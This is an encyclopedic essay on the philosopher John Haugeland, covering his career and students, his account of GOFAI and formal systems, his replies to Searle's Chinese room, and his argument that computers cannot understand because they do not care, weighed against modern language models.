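# John Haugeland: his career and his philosophy of mind, machines and Heidegger

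## Haugeland's career, teachers and books

John Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher who wrote about minds, computers and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh for twenty-five years and then at the University of Chicago. Outside philosophy, people know him mostly for coining the name "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985 for the older, rule-based kind of artificial intelligence. Philosophers also remember him for the claim that computers don't understand anything because they don't give a damn, and for a reading of Heidegger that was unfinished when he died.

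Much of Haugeland's writing bears on intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. The belief that a bridge is closed is about the bridge, and so is the sentence "the bridge is closed", but the bridge itself isn't about anything. (This sense of the word is separate from doing something intentionally, or on purpose.) A thought can be about something and still be false, or be about something that doesn't exist. Someone can believe the bridge is closed when it is open, and explorers have looked for cities that never existed, but nobody can walk across a bridge that isn't there. So it is hard to see how a physical object, whether a brain or a computer, can be about anything. Haugeland wrote the entry on intentionality in *The Oxford Companion to the Mind* (1987) with Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind with whom he later argued at length in print. A former student, commenting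 on MetaFilter's *John Haugeland, 1945-2010* (2010), an online death notice, remembered him stressing the word "to" strangely hard in class, and attributed the habit to his interest in how a thought points to its object.

### Sluga's student or Dreyfus's?

Haugeland was from Harrisburg, Illinois, and took his first degree, in physics, at Harvey Mudd College in California in 1966. He then spent two years in Tonga with the Peace Corps, the US government's volunteer programme, before going to graduate school in philosophy at Berkeley. He began teaching at Pittsburgh in 1974 and finished his doctorate in 1976. His dissertation was called "Truth and Understanding", a title that would also fit much of his later work.

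Sources differ on whose doctoral student Haugeland was. Herder's *John Haugeland*, a publisher's note on his career, names his supervisor as Hans Sluga, a Berkeley philosopher best known for his work on Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. But Kraatz (2017), in *Giving a Damn*, a German review of the essay collection of that name, counts Haugeland in the first generation of doctoral students of Hubert Dreyfus, also at Berkeley, along with Charles Guignon and John Richardson. William Blattner, who wrote his own dissertation under Haugeland, reconciles the two accounts in *In Memoriam, John Haugeland, 1945-2010*, where he calls Dreyfus Haugeland's "de facto doctoral advisor". So Sluga supervised the thesis, and Dreyfus was the mentor whose subjects, Heidegger and the limits of computers, Haugeland took up.

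Dreyfus was by then AI's most prominent philosophical critic. In 1964 he wrote a report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Brey (2001) describes it as the first detailed critique of AI to be published. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first problem-solving programs, criticised it vigorously, and RAND released it the next year over their objections. Dreyfus became famous with his book *What Computers Can't Do*, published in 1972.

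Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had taken some large philosophical assumptions for granted: that the mind works by applying rules to bits of information, that all knowledge fits into such rules, and that the world comes already divided into separate facts for the rules to work on. He held that people can behave in an orderly way without consulting rules because they have bodies, are already in a situation, and have needs that shape that situation. He also did not think that more work of the same kind would eventually succeed. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books highlighted his refusal to treat the step from simple problems to complex ones as a mere increase in quantity, and listed abilities that Dreyfus thought no computer could imitate, such as being dimly aware that some ill-defined factor is relevant. His emphasis on human needs is the part of his argument closest to what Haugeland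 later argued about caring.

In 1974, two years before his dissertation, Haugeland published *The Computer as a Mistaken Model of the Mind* with his teacher, Dreyfus. Their criticism was aimed at psychology more than engineering, specifically at the proposal that psychological explanations might take the form of computer programs. They granted that the proposal was potentially revolutionary and seemed to come close to an ideal of scientific explanation, but they thought its appeal was itself a reason for caution. They wanted its hidden assumptions made explicit before psychologists adopted it, since this might reveal difficulties and equivocations.

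The philosopher Charles Taylor had already criticised behaviourism, which explained what people do without reference to anything going on inside them. In a note, Dreyfus and Haugeland offered their paper as a parallel critique of mentalism, the school that had replaced behaviourism and that explains behaviour by inner states and processes. They called context dependence, the way the meaning of a word or an action varies with its setting, unprogrammable, and referred readers to Dreyfus's 1972 book for the problem. They also cited Plato, Hobbes and Leibniz alongside Simon and Newell, as Dreyfus liked to do. The idea that thinking is calculation is much older than the computer, and Haugeland kept returning to that history when he wrote about AI on his own.

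### Pittsburgh and the books on AI

Haugeland stayed at Pittsburgh until 1999 and was a full professor from 1986. He spent 1979–80 as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. The center's page on him lists one book from the fellowship, the anthology *Mind Design* (1981).

*Mind Design* collected papers by people who were building AI and people who doubted it. The contributors included Newell, Simon, Marvin Minsky and David Marr, as well as Dreyfus and John Searle, another Berkeley philosopher, who argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. The volume also had papers by the philosophers Dennett, Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Donald Davidson. Haugeland contributed a critical paper and a long introduction to the field, *Semantic engines*. In the introduction, Haugeland (1981) warned readers that "cognitive science" and "AI" are narrower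 terms than they sound. He used "cognitive science" only for theories with the outlook people call "information processing" or "symbol manipulation", and he called AI "a kind of distilled essence" of it. His early criticisms of AI should therefore be read as criticisms of this one approach, not of every machine that might be built.

The former undergraduate student who wrote the MetaFilter notice credited the anthology with setting the agenda for much of cognitive science and philosophy of mind over two decades, but admitted to being heavily biased. Haugeland edited a second edition in 1997, which added work on neural networks. Carl Craver and Colin Klein brought out a third in 2023, with Haugeland still credited as an editor thirteen years after his death.

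*Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) is Haugeland's book for readers with no background in the subject. It explains what it would mean for a machine to think by manipulating symbols, and it introduced the name GOFAI. According to the University of Chicago's obituary, the book was translated into five languages and acclaimed for its style as well as its analysis. Haugeland liked to teach with jokes. His paper "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990) sorts philosophers who have tried to explain intentionality into positions on a baseball field. Clark Remington, a graduate student who worked with him until Haugeland's death, thought it typical of him to use humour to get to the heart of a problem.

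Those two books are mostly about other people's ideas. The main book of Haugeland's own ideas is *Having Thought* (1998), which collects thirteen essays from across his career under the headings mind, matter, meaning and truth. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *John Haugeland* shows which essays fall under each heading. The essays on mind include his critique of cognitivism, the view of the mind as a symbol processor, and a 1979 paper on what it takes to understand ordinary language. Those on matter include two papers on supervenience, the thesis that nothing mental can differ unless something physical differs. Those on meaning include the baseball paper, "Mind Embodied and Embedded" and "Representational Genera". Dennett said he would dissect the last of these at length if he ever wrote a manual on how to do philosophy.

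The last group, on truth, contains "Pattern and Being", which Haugeland wrote for a volume on Dennett, and an essay comparing Dennett with Searle on understanding. It ends with "Truth and Rule-Following", a paper of nearly sixty pages, new in 1998, in which he most fully developed his view that knowing objects depends on commitment. He called the collection's introduction "Toward a New Existentialism", an unusual title for a philosopher of cognitive science and a fair indication of where his work was heading.

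### Chicago, Asilomar and the students

In 1999 Haugeland moved to Chicago. The next year he and his colleague James Conant published *The Road Since Structure*, an edition of philosophical essays by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. The essays come from Kuhn's last decades, which he spent rethinking his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Haugeland had been using Kuhn's notion of a scientific paradigm since at least the introduction to *Mind Design*.

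A Guggenheim Fellowship in 2003 allowed him to start a book on Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), provisionally titled *Heidegger Disclosed*. He chaired the philosophy department from July 2004 to June 2007, and in 2006 the university made him David B. and Clara E. Stern Professor. His colleague Robert Pippin called him an exemplary chair, without egoism but with firm principles about philosophy and academic life. He was never a president of the American Philosophical Association. *Anexo:Presidentes de la American Philosophical Association* lists Searle, Dennett and Dreyfus among the divisional presidents but not Haugeland. He is also absent from Firth, Kaplan and colleagues' *Presidential Addresses of the American Philosophical Association 1981-1990* (2013), nor does his university's obituary list such an office.

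The Heidegger book grew out of decades of discussion. In the 1970s a number of English-speaking philosophers had begun to read *Being and Time* afresh, connect it with their colleagues' work, and put it in plain language, which was difficult because Heidegger's German is hard even for Germans. Blattner counts Haugeland among the leading scholars in this movement. One place they met was Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, at a series of meetings that Dreyfus had helped to inspire. Haugeland joined in the second year. Keynote speakers over the years included Taylor and Sluga, who, like Dreyfus, had taught Haugeland at Berkeley. Haugeland and his wife, Joan Wellman, became the social centre of the meetings as well as an intellectual one, and gave parties with plenty of wine.

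Blattner, who took his doctorate in 1989 with work on Heidegger and Kant, was the first of Haugeland's students at Pittsburgh. Quill Kukla (Pittsburgh, 1996) also studied Heidegger with him. His students at Chicago included Matthew Shockey (2004), Joseph Schear (2006), whom he supervised jointly with Pippin, and Katherine Withy (2009), who worked with him and Jonathan Lear. Tim van Gelder, who wrote his dissertation under Haugeland, became known for arguing that cognitive scientists should model thinking as a dynamical system, which changes continuously over time, rather than as a digital computer. Danielle Macbeth and Zed Adams also took their doctorates with Haugeland, and both have since written on his work.

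### Death and the posthumous books

Haugeland retired in the spring of 2010 (Leiter Reports, *In Memoriam*, 2010). That May, his Chicago colleagues held a conference in his honour called "Mind, Meaning, and Understanding". He had a heart attack during the conference, on 22 May, and died on 23 June at the age of 65.

The Heidegger book was about two-thirds complete. Pippin said at the time that, if it appeared, it was sure to be one of the most important works on Heidegger. Joseph Rouse, a philosopher from the Asilomar circle, published the manuscript in 2013 in *Dasein Disclosed*, together with all of Haugeland's other writings on Heidegger. "Dasein" is Heidegger's term for the kind of being that humans have, and Haugeland understood it in a way that few other readers did. The essays in the volume are finished, unlike the book manuscript.

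*Giving a Damn* (2017), which Adams edited with Jacob Browning, collects replies to Haugeland. The editors wanted people to read or reread him as more than a significant figure in the cognitive science of his day. Blattner, Kukla, Macbeth and Rouse contributed, as did John McDowell, a colleague from Pittsburgh. The volume also includes a previously unpublished essay by Haugeland, "Two Dogmas of Rationalism", in which he attacked the idea that whatever is intelligible about the world can be expressed in statements of fact. In his reply, McDowell says he thinks Haugeland could have kept most of what he wanted without giving up on rationalism. Kraatz observes that the contributors argue with Haugeland more than they write about him.

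## What "good old-fashioned AI" claimed, and how Haugeland judged it

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning". In "Semantic engines", Haugeland asked why it took three hundred years for anyone to do much with this idea, and he blamed three old problems. First, if minds aren't physical, it is hard to see how a decision could move an arm without breaking the laws of physics. Second, if thoughts follow the rules of reason, something has to understand the thoughts and apply the rules. That seems to require a little person inside the head, whose own thinking then needs explaining. Third, since nobody can observe a thought, a psychologist can invent any number of beliefs and desires to explain an action, with no way to check which are right.

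A chess computer doesn't seem to raise any of these problems. Nobody thinks it has a soul, it follows rules without a little person inside (Haugeland jokingly called this a "compunculus"), and there is a definite answer to which steps it went through before it moved. So perhaps people are computers too. Haugeland found this idea inspiring, but he thought it had to be stated properly before anyone could judge it, so he started by explaining what a computer is.

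### Chess, helicopters and strokes

Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system. A formal system is a game in which players move tokens according to rules. To define one, a designer must specify the tokens, the starting position, and the moves allowed from each position. In chess, the tokens are the pieces. Nothing outside the game affects it, such as the weather or the price of the chess set. There are no borderline cases, since a bishop is either on a given square or not. A player can find out whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a system digital if it has all these properties.

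So the material of the pieces doesn't matter. In an ornamental chess set every pawn may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the rules treat them alike. Haugeland remarked that people could play peg solitaire with helicopters, given a big enough board, and the same goes for chess. He also described a game of moving dominoes between two baskets that is equivalent to peg solitaire. Every position and move in one game has a counterpart in the other, although the domino game has no pegs, jumps or board. If thinking were a formal system in this sense, a brain and a computer could both run it.

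Digital systems are also exact. A poker player who bets 613 units in chips bets exactly 613. If the players used tablespoons of coloured sand instead, a two per cent error in measuring the six hundreds would come to twelve units, four times the value of the three ones. Digital tokens prevent such errors from piling up over a long chain of steps.

A formal system is automatic when a machine makes the moves by itself. Alan Turing proved that a single machine, suitably programmed, can imitate every other machine of the kind he had defined. An ordinary computer can do the same, except that its memory is limited. One physical object can therefore be several machines at once. A computer may be shuffling ones and zeros at one level of description and playing chess at another, and Haugeland thought it foolish to say that it is really only shuffling ones and zeros.

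The machine also has to choose among the legal moves, which is usually the hard part. A chess player has thirty-odd options each turn, so looking five full moves ahead means considering about a quadrillion possibilities, and looking through a typical forty-move game means considering about 10^120. If a program could pick out three relevant options each turn, looking five moves ahead would mean considering only 59,049 possibilities. But there is no foolproof way to tell which moves are relevant, because a move that looks terrible is sometimes brilliant. Programmers rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work most of the time, and a computer can follow a bad heuristic without error and still lose.

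So far the tokens don't mean anything. We can see what an interpretation adds by looking at a game much simpler than chess, in which the tokens are groups of strokes. The only move is to pick two groups, say II and III, and make a third by copying out all the strokes of one and then all those of the other, which gives IIIII. Someone could play perfectly without having heard of numbers.

If each group stands for the number of strokes in it and the move is read as addition, then joining II and III into IIIII means that two plus three is five, which is true. Every other legal move also gives a true sum, because copying both groups always gives as many strokes as the two had together. If II instead stands for seven, III for two and IIIII for four, the move is still legal, but it means that seven plus two is four. Changing IIIII to nine would make that sum true, but I and IIII also make IIIII,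 so their meanings would have to add up to nine as well. An arbitrary reading therefore soon produces a false sum.

Other readings of the strokes work as well as counting them. Each stroke could stand for ten. Or II could stand for four, III for eight and IIIII for thirty-two, provided that joining means multiplying. Haugeland accepted that the game alone doesn't settle what the strokes mean, and wrote that formal tokens never favour one interpretation over another by themselves. But interpretations that make sense of a whole system are rare. He imagined a machine that prints fifteen familiar symbols in what looks like a random order, such as "=5=1÷". There are over a trillion ways to swap the symbols' meanings around, and most of them give gibberish. One of them makes every output he listed a true equation, with "=5=1÷" meaning 1 + 1 = 2. A reader using that key can translate an output beginning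 "7401" as "9 − 6 =" and predict that the next symbol will be the one for three. Haugeland took such predictions as evidence that the interpretation really connects the symbols with numbers.

### The puzzle of mechanical reason

In *The Very Idea* Haugeland presented all this as the solution to a puzzle about the idea that reasoning is the manipulation of symbols. If the manipulator pays attention to what the symbols mean, it doesn't seem to be a mere mechanism, since meanings exert no physical force. But if it ignores what they mean, it doesn't seem to be reasoning, "because what's reasonable depends crucially on what the symbols mean".

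The formalist answer is that the manipulator can ignore the meanings as long as its designer has chosen the rules well. In the stroke game, the player attends only to shapes, yet the results are true. On a larger scale, logicians start from axioms that are true under some interpretation and use rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood, so everything they derive is true as well. Haugeland's slogan was that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where the syntax is the formal side of the game and the semantics is what its tokens mean. He borrowed Dennett's term "semantic engine" for a machine that works this way.

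John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, didn't find the puzzle very deep. In his 1987 draft *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (the misspelling is McCarthy's), he asked whether a pocket calculator pays attention to meanings. He also pointed out that even people can't reason by attending to meanings alone. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, the Tortoise refuses to draw a conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that it follows. The Tortoise then demands another premise to justify that step, and so on forever. McCarthy concluded that at some point the logic has to be part of the machinery. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a reasoner must consult the meaning of every rule before using it, and it supports the formalist answer.

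But the answer comes with a guarantee only where truth is all that matters, as in algebra. In most talk, other things matter too. Questions and jokes are neither true nor false, and a true statement can be a stupid thing to say. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false but makes far more sense than a true remark about arithmetic. Haugeland listed other things that an interpretation has to take into account: common-sense inference, reliable links with the surroundings through sensors and limbs, and the conditions for acts such as promising or giving orders. He joked that in place of truth-preservation the rules would need "nonasininity-preservation", and admitted that nobody knew what that would be. He called this one of the deepest challenges for cognitive science, because following formal rules had been proven to preserve sense only in some formal systems, and it was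 still just a hope that this would work for conversation.

### GOFAI's two claims

GOFAI was the bet that the hope would be fulfilled for intelligence in general. Haugeland reduced it to two claims. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because of "our capacity to think about them reasonably", which includes thinking they aren't aware of. The second is that this capacity amounts to "a faculty for internal 'automatic' symbol manipulation". Descartes could have accepted the first claim, but he would have denied that a mechanism could reason. Dreyfus rejected both claims.

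GOFAI is therefore much narrower than AI. Haugeland excluded commercial programs that aren't meant to model how people think, and any alien intellect that computers might turn out to have. Neural networks aren't GOFAI either. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals along connections of varying strength, and it learns by adjusting those strengths. Engineers usually run one on a digital computer, so at a low level of description it is an automatic formal system. But the numbers inside it needn't individually stand for cats or mats, and it doesn't reach its answers by applying rules of reasoning to symbols for them. In the interview Pagondiotis and Haugeland, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland said he called the programme "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s many younger researchers were already leaving it for neural networks.

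Haugeland insisted that the theory behind GOFAI "actually says something about the world that could be false". People might not be semantic engines, and he didn't think a philosopher could settle the matter by analysing the word "think". In 1981 he distinguished two ways of arguing against cognitive science. Someone who uses the "hollow shell" strategy grants that a machine might behave just as if it understood, but denies that it would really understand, because it lacks some further ingredient such as consciousness. Someone who uses the "poor substitute" strategy predicts that such machines won't behave that well. Haugeland likened the first to claiming that no drink brewed from coal tar could count as wine, whatever its taste, and the second to claiming that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. He thought the second strategy much more likely to succeed, but its success depends on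 how the machines turn out, and "the results are just not in yet".

### Boxes, pens and tables

The results he was waiting for concerned common sense. His favourite illustration in the 2006 interview came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, who in 1960 considered the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen. People see at once that a box wouldn't fit inside a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and both kinds of pen, but it would also store many other facts about them and would have to work out that size matters here. If it tries combinations of facts until one settles the question, the number of combinations explodes, as in chess. Context makes the problem harder, because after "They never found the microfilm", the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen after all.

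In chess, at least, the rules fix what could be relevant, whereas in everyday life almost anything could be. Haugeland called relevance the defining problem of GOFAI and described a generation's results on it as "never better than dismal". Translation programs now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's, but they use neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, so their success doesn't support GOFAI.

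The frame problem is closely related. When something happens, a system has to work out which of its beliefs to update and which still hold. Suppose a robot pushes a table across a room. The table is still brown and the door is still shut, but the cup on the table has moved too, and the lamp may have come unplugged. If the robot assumes that only what it pushed has changed, it will look for the cup in the wrong place. Checking all its beliefs after every push would take too long, and almost all of them are unaffected. It needs to consider only the beliefs that the push might have changed, so it has to recognise which ones are relevant before it reasons about them. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named the problem in 1969, and in his notes McCarthy called Haugeland's treatment of it reasonable.

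By 2006 Haugeland thought the way GOFAI had run into difficulties and then collapsed showed that the approach was misguided, though he still didn't know of any argument that the problem of common-sense knowledge is unsolvable in principle. By then he put more weight on another failure. GOFAI researchers had concentrated on language and treated perception and skilled action as mere input and output, mostly, he said, because nobody had any serious idea how to build them. Haugeland thought that people's use of language depends on these skills and can't be separated from them. If so, giving programs more facts wouldn't have helped much.

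### McCarthy's review

McCarthy objected that Haugeland had treated AI as a branch of biology rather than computer science. He compared AI with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints. Someone who works on linear programming doesn't need a theory of how people solve such problems. AI researchers likewise ask how a machine with limited information and computing power should decide what to do, and they seldom ask what intelligence is.

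He also complained that Haugeland had left out expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge in a narrow field, and the use of mathematical logic to represent facts about the world. An example from checkers shows why logic mattered to him. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned how much weight to give features of a position, such as the number of kings. But a king can pin two opposing pieces against the edge of the board, and this can lose the game for the other side thirty moves later, too far ahead for the program to calculate. A person can read about the trick in a book and use it. McCarthy wanted people to be able to tell programs such things without knowing how the programs worked inside. Otherwise, he wrote, teaching a program would be like "education by brain surgery". Logic appealed to him because a fact stated in logic can be useful for purposes nobody had in mind when they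 wrote it down.

His most important objection to the thesis itself was that GOFAI doesn't need the claim that intelligence is computation, only the claim that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. Hormones might affect human decisions in a way that isn't digital, but that would be a matter for physiologists, and programmers could simulate the hormones if they had to. He also disagreed that the thesis is empirical and thought it was more like an open conjecture in mathematics.

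Haugeland had answered some of this in advance. He wrote in the opening pages of *The Very Idea* that he would discuss AI only as a part of cognitive science, because the only theoretical reason to take it more seriously than "clockwork fiction" was the suggestion that our own minds work by computation. He therefore had no need to cover expert systems, and it is no objection that many AI researchers had other aims. The restriction also explains the dispute over whether the thesis is empirical, since each man was right about the thesis he had in mind. It is an empirical question whether human minds work by manipulating symbols, but whether some possible program would behave intelligently does look more like a question in mathematics.

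The complaint about logic is harder to answer, since reasoning with explicit sentences is about as pure as GOFAI gets. Haugeland's doubts also apply to McCarthy's weaker thesis, because a program that stores its knowledge in logic still has to find the relevant sentences, whether or not anyone offers it as a model of the mind. McCarthy still called the book excellent, and in another draft of the review he wrote that Haugeland had got the very idea "essentially correct".

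### Searle's room and Haugeland's demon

The most famous hollow-shell argument comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagined himself in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for responding to Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up what to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, running a program can't be enough for understanding. Searle's main example was a group of programs from Yale that answered questions about stories, but he meant the argument to cover any simulation of a mind on a Turing machine. He argued that a program lacks the causal powers by which a brain produces intentionality, and that a machine could think only if it had powers equal to those.

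Haugeland agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. He told Pagondiotis that this was "quite beside the point", because nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand. The hope was that a whole system, with the processor as one part, would understand. Searle had already replied to this objection. He argued that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

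In "Syntax, Semantics, Physics" (2002), Haugeland answered that the man would then be carrying out, step by step, the operations that are supposed to make up another mind. The man's own ignorance of Chinese would be no evidence of whether that mind understood it. The point about levels applies here too, since a circuit that shuffles ones and zeros needn't know any chess for the computer to play it. Haugeland also denied Searle's claim that a program is pure syntax, because a processor has to respond to each instruction as a prescription to do something. This gives the instructions a meaning, though it doesn't yet give one to the Chinese characters.

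Haugeland's first reply to Searle, a short commentary published alongside Searle's 1980 article, had been more aggressive. He argued that if Searle's reasoning worked against programs, it would work against brains too. He supposed that the causal powers needed for understanding are the powers of neurons to affect one another with chemical transmitters. He then imagined a Chinese-speaking woman whose neurons are all coated with a film that blocks the transmitters. A very fast demon sees what each neuron would have released and stimulates its neighbours to the same effect. The woman talks as before, but the demon now has the causal powers, and he understands only English. By Searle's reasoning, then, the right causal powers aren't enough for understanding either.

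Searle replied that the woman's neurons still have the right powers and just need some help from the demon. If someone has to wake him in the morning by massaging his head, he added, that doesn't show that his brain is incapable of consciousness. This seems right about the woman. But if she understands Chinese although the demon doesn't, then a system can understand even when whoever does the work inside it doesn't, so Searle can't use the man's ignorance as evidence that the room fails to understand. He can still hold that brains have the right causal powers and programs don't, but he needs another argument for it.

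Haugeland and Searle also disagreed about what gives a state meaning of its own. The words in a book have only the meaning people give them, and Haugeland called intentionality "original" when it isn't borrowed in this way. He suggested in the commentary that states with original intentionality are active, in that they interact with one another as their meanings require, and in rich enough ways. Searle objected that his car engine has no intentionality, even though an observer can interpret it as active in all sorts of rich ways, and that a human baby has intentionality even though it does very little.

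Haugeland came to agree with Searle that a program isn't sufficient for understanding. He said in 2006 that he was "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility for what they value and do, which by then he thought was necessary for original intentionality. But he always thought the right behaviour would matter. In "Semantic engines" he wrote that a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met evidence against them, which would suggest the opinions were really its own. Searle thought such a robot would still understand nothing if it had only its program to go on. Haugeland doubted that anyone could build one out of symbols and rules, partly because it would have to care whether its opinions were true.

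## Why Haugeland said computers do not understand

Haugeland made caring the central issue in *Understanding natural language* (1979), a paper about what it takes to follow ordinary English. He wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He chose language as the test because nobody can understand a text without understanding what it is about, so a machine that could read would need to know about much more than words. The test is also easy to apply, since a machine passes if a text enables it to answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer.

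Most of the paper describes four kinds of holism. Holism here is the view that we can't make sense of a part, such as a sentence, without considering some larger whole. The whole may be a game, everything people ordinarily know, the situation in a story, or the reader's own life.

### What a reader has to know

Suppose someone claims that an unfamiliar object is playing chess, and a sceptic doubts it. Haugeland says the claimant must specify which of the object's behaviours count as inputs and outputs, give a reliable way of translating them into chess moves, and then invite the sceptic to play against it. One flash of light proves nothing, because anyone can call it a knight move. But if the flashes, translated the same way every time, keep turning out to be legal and sensible moves, the sceptic has to accept the claim. An output makes sense as a move only in a particular position, which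 depends on all the moves before it. Haugeland called this the holism of intentional interpretation.

Similarly, we can't decide what someone believes about one thing without making assumptions about what else he believes. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of someone who lies down in the middle of a road. We might think he is protesting against heavy lorries or, if we suppose he thinks he is in his bedroom, that he is just tired.

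Common-sense holism concerns what readers know about the world. One of Haugeland's examples is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could refer to the bathtub, but readers know that people leave wet coats where they can drip. In another example, a toreador's pants "seemed painted on", and readers understand that he was not wearing paint. As with Bar-Hillel's box and pen, readers can't tell in advance what common sense the next sentence will require, whereas a translator can decide beforehand how to interpret chess moves.

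Haugeland illustrated situation holism with a story about Khoja, a wise fool of Turkish folk tales. Khoja looks down a well one evening, sees the moon, and decides to rescue it. He throws in a hook on a rope, which catches on a hidden rock. He pulls until the hook comes loose, falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky, and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection. Readers have to work out what is happening in the well and what Khoja thinks is happening, and keep both in mind to the end. Haugeland made a similar point about detective stories, where only the whole plot determines which words needed careful reading.

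### What a reader has to care about

A friend of Haugeland's had a pet white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it climbed so high inside the leg of her jeans that she couldn't walk without risk of squashing it. She had to take them down in public to get it out, which she did "very sheepishly", and the passers-by applauded. Haugeland thought the story was funny mostly because of her embarrassment. To feel embarrassed, a person must have a sense of self that matters to them and that events can compromise. He added that German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful, and that a translator has to appreciate the embarrassment to choose the right one.

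In another story, Ralph asks Lucifer why heaven threw out someone so brilliant and beautiful. Lucifer sits on a rock and tells Ralph to keep praising him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns. "That's all I said," Lucifer sighs. The joke is that he passes off a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip. Readers understand it because they have felt guilty themselves and been tempted to make light of what they did.

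Haugeland also used a fable of Aesop's in which a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farmer's animals. The farmer then offers the snake sweets and friendship, saying they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son and the snake can never forget its tail. A reader who thought the two losses simply cancelled out might wonder why the snake refused.

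Haugeland concluded that guilt, folly and self-respect can matter only to someone who has a lasting sense of who they are and cares about it, and that only such a person can read. He called this existential holism. He also thought that everyday talk, apart from narrow tasks such as booking flights, is as full of things that matter to people as literature is, so programmers could not start with everyday talk and leave literature for later.

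### The argument and how far it goes

Haugeland argued that some texts make sense only to a reader who grasps what matters in them, such as the embarrassment in the rat story. He held that only a being to whom things matter can grasp that, and that computers can't understand those texts because nothing matters to them.

Haugeland meant his claim about computers to apply to the machines of his day. He wrote that machines "(at present)" lack any personality, and that "on these grounds" nothing can really matter to them. This leaves open whether someone could build a computer that cares. In 2006 he went much further, saying he was quite confident that computational machines can't take responsibility. The 1979 paper contains no argument for this stronger claim.

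A reader who misses the embarrassment seems to miss the point of the rat story. But Haugeland also said that existential holism is essential to understanding any text that has meaning in the familiar sense, and a few stories can't establish that. "The train leaves at nine" doesn't seem to require a reader who can feel guilt. A defender could reply that a reader who can't feel guilt wouldn't notice when the sentence is a reproach to someone who is running late. This would be a serious handicap in conversation, but the reader would still know when the train leaves.

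### Language models and the 1979 examples

In 1979 Haugeland's argument was partly a prediction that if a machine doesn't care about anything, it will get the rat story wrong. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, have made this prediction hard to defend.

The raincoat sentence resembles the puzzles in the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. The puzzles come in pairs, and the raincoat sentence's partner could end "because it was still empty", which would make "it" the bathtub. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) report that by 2019 several systems based on language models, after extra training on such puzzles, got more than 90 per cent right. Joseph Lemelin, a philosopher at Stony Brook University, gave Haugeland's sentence to ChatGPT. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, reports that ChatGPT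 said the raincoat was wet and explained that a wet bathtub would not be a clear reason to leave a coat there. He accepts that language models now appear to meet the conditions of the first three holisms. Current models can also explain why the rat's owner was embarrassed and pick a suitable German word for "sheepishly".

People disagree about what this success means. The designers of the Winograd challenge expected that only a system "thinking in the full-bodied sense" could pass. In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) question whether the puzzles tested common sense at all. The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026), a blog post prompted by rereading Haugeland, defends the view that a large language model necessarily includes a model of the world in general, though its author calls this an empirical question.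 The history fits Haugeland's holism about common sense fairly well, because programmers who wrote down facts one at a time got nowhere near ordinary conversation, while the systems that succeeded learned from a vast range of texts at once.

His claim about caring is harder to defend. Either language models care about something, or a system can answer questions about embarrassment correctly without caring. Most people would choose the second option, which raises the question of whether answering correctly amounts to grasping what matters.

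People can grasp concerns that they don't share. An anthropologist can learn exactly what counts as an insult under a code of honour she doesn't care about. Haugeland could reply that she can draw on her own pride, just as his readers have felt guilt, though on a smaller scale than Lucifer. A harder case is someone who has never felt guilt but has learned from other people how it makes them behave. He might predict guilty people very well and translate a novel about them without a mistake. Some would say he understands guilt, and others that he only knows a great deal about it.

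By the question-answering test in Haugeland's paper, he does understand it, and so does a language model that answers equally well. To deny this, Haugeland would have to give up the test and use the "hollow shell" strategy, accepting the behaviour but denying the understanding. He had considered that strategy the weaker one.

### If the answers always make sense

Some writers think that good enough answers settle whether a system understands. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) predicts that language systems will behave in such complex ways that the easiest explanation will be that they understand, want and intend things. In most situations, it would then be redundant to ask whether they really understand. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, holds that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He is challenging anyone who disagrees to name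 a test that a system without understanding would fail.

This applies Haugeland's own reasoning about chess to conversation. If a sceptic has to give in after an evening of sensible moves, it is hard to see why he shouldn't give in after a month of sensible replies. Haugeland's best answer, I think, is that playing chess is nothing more than making legal and sensible moves, whereas someone who says "I'm sorry" is supposed to be sorry. That seems right about apologies, but it is much less clear that explaining a joke requires anything beyond a good explanation.

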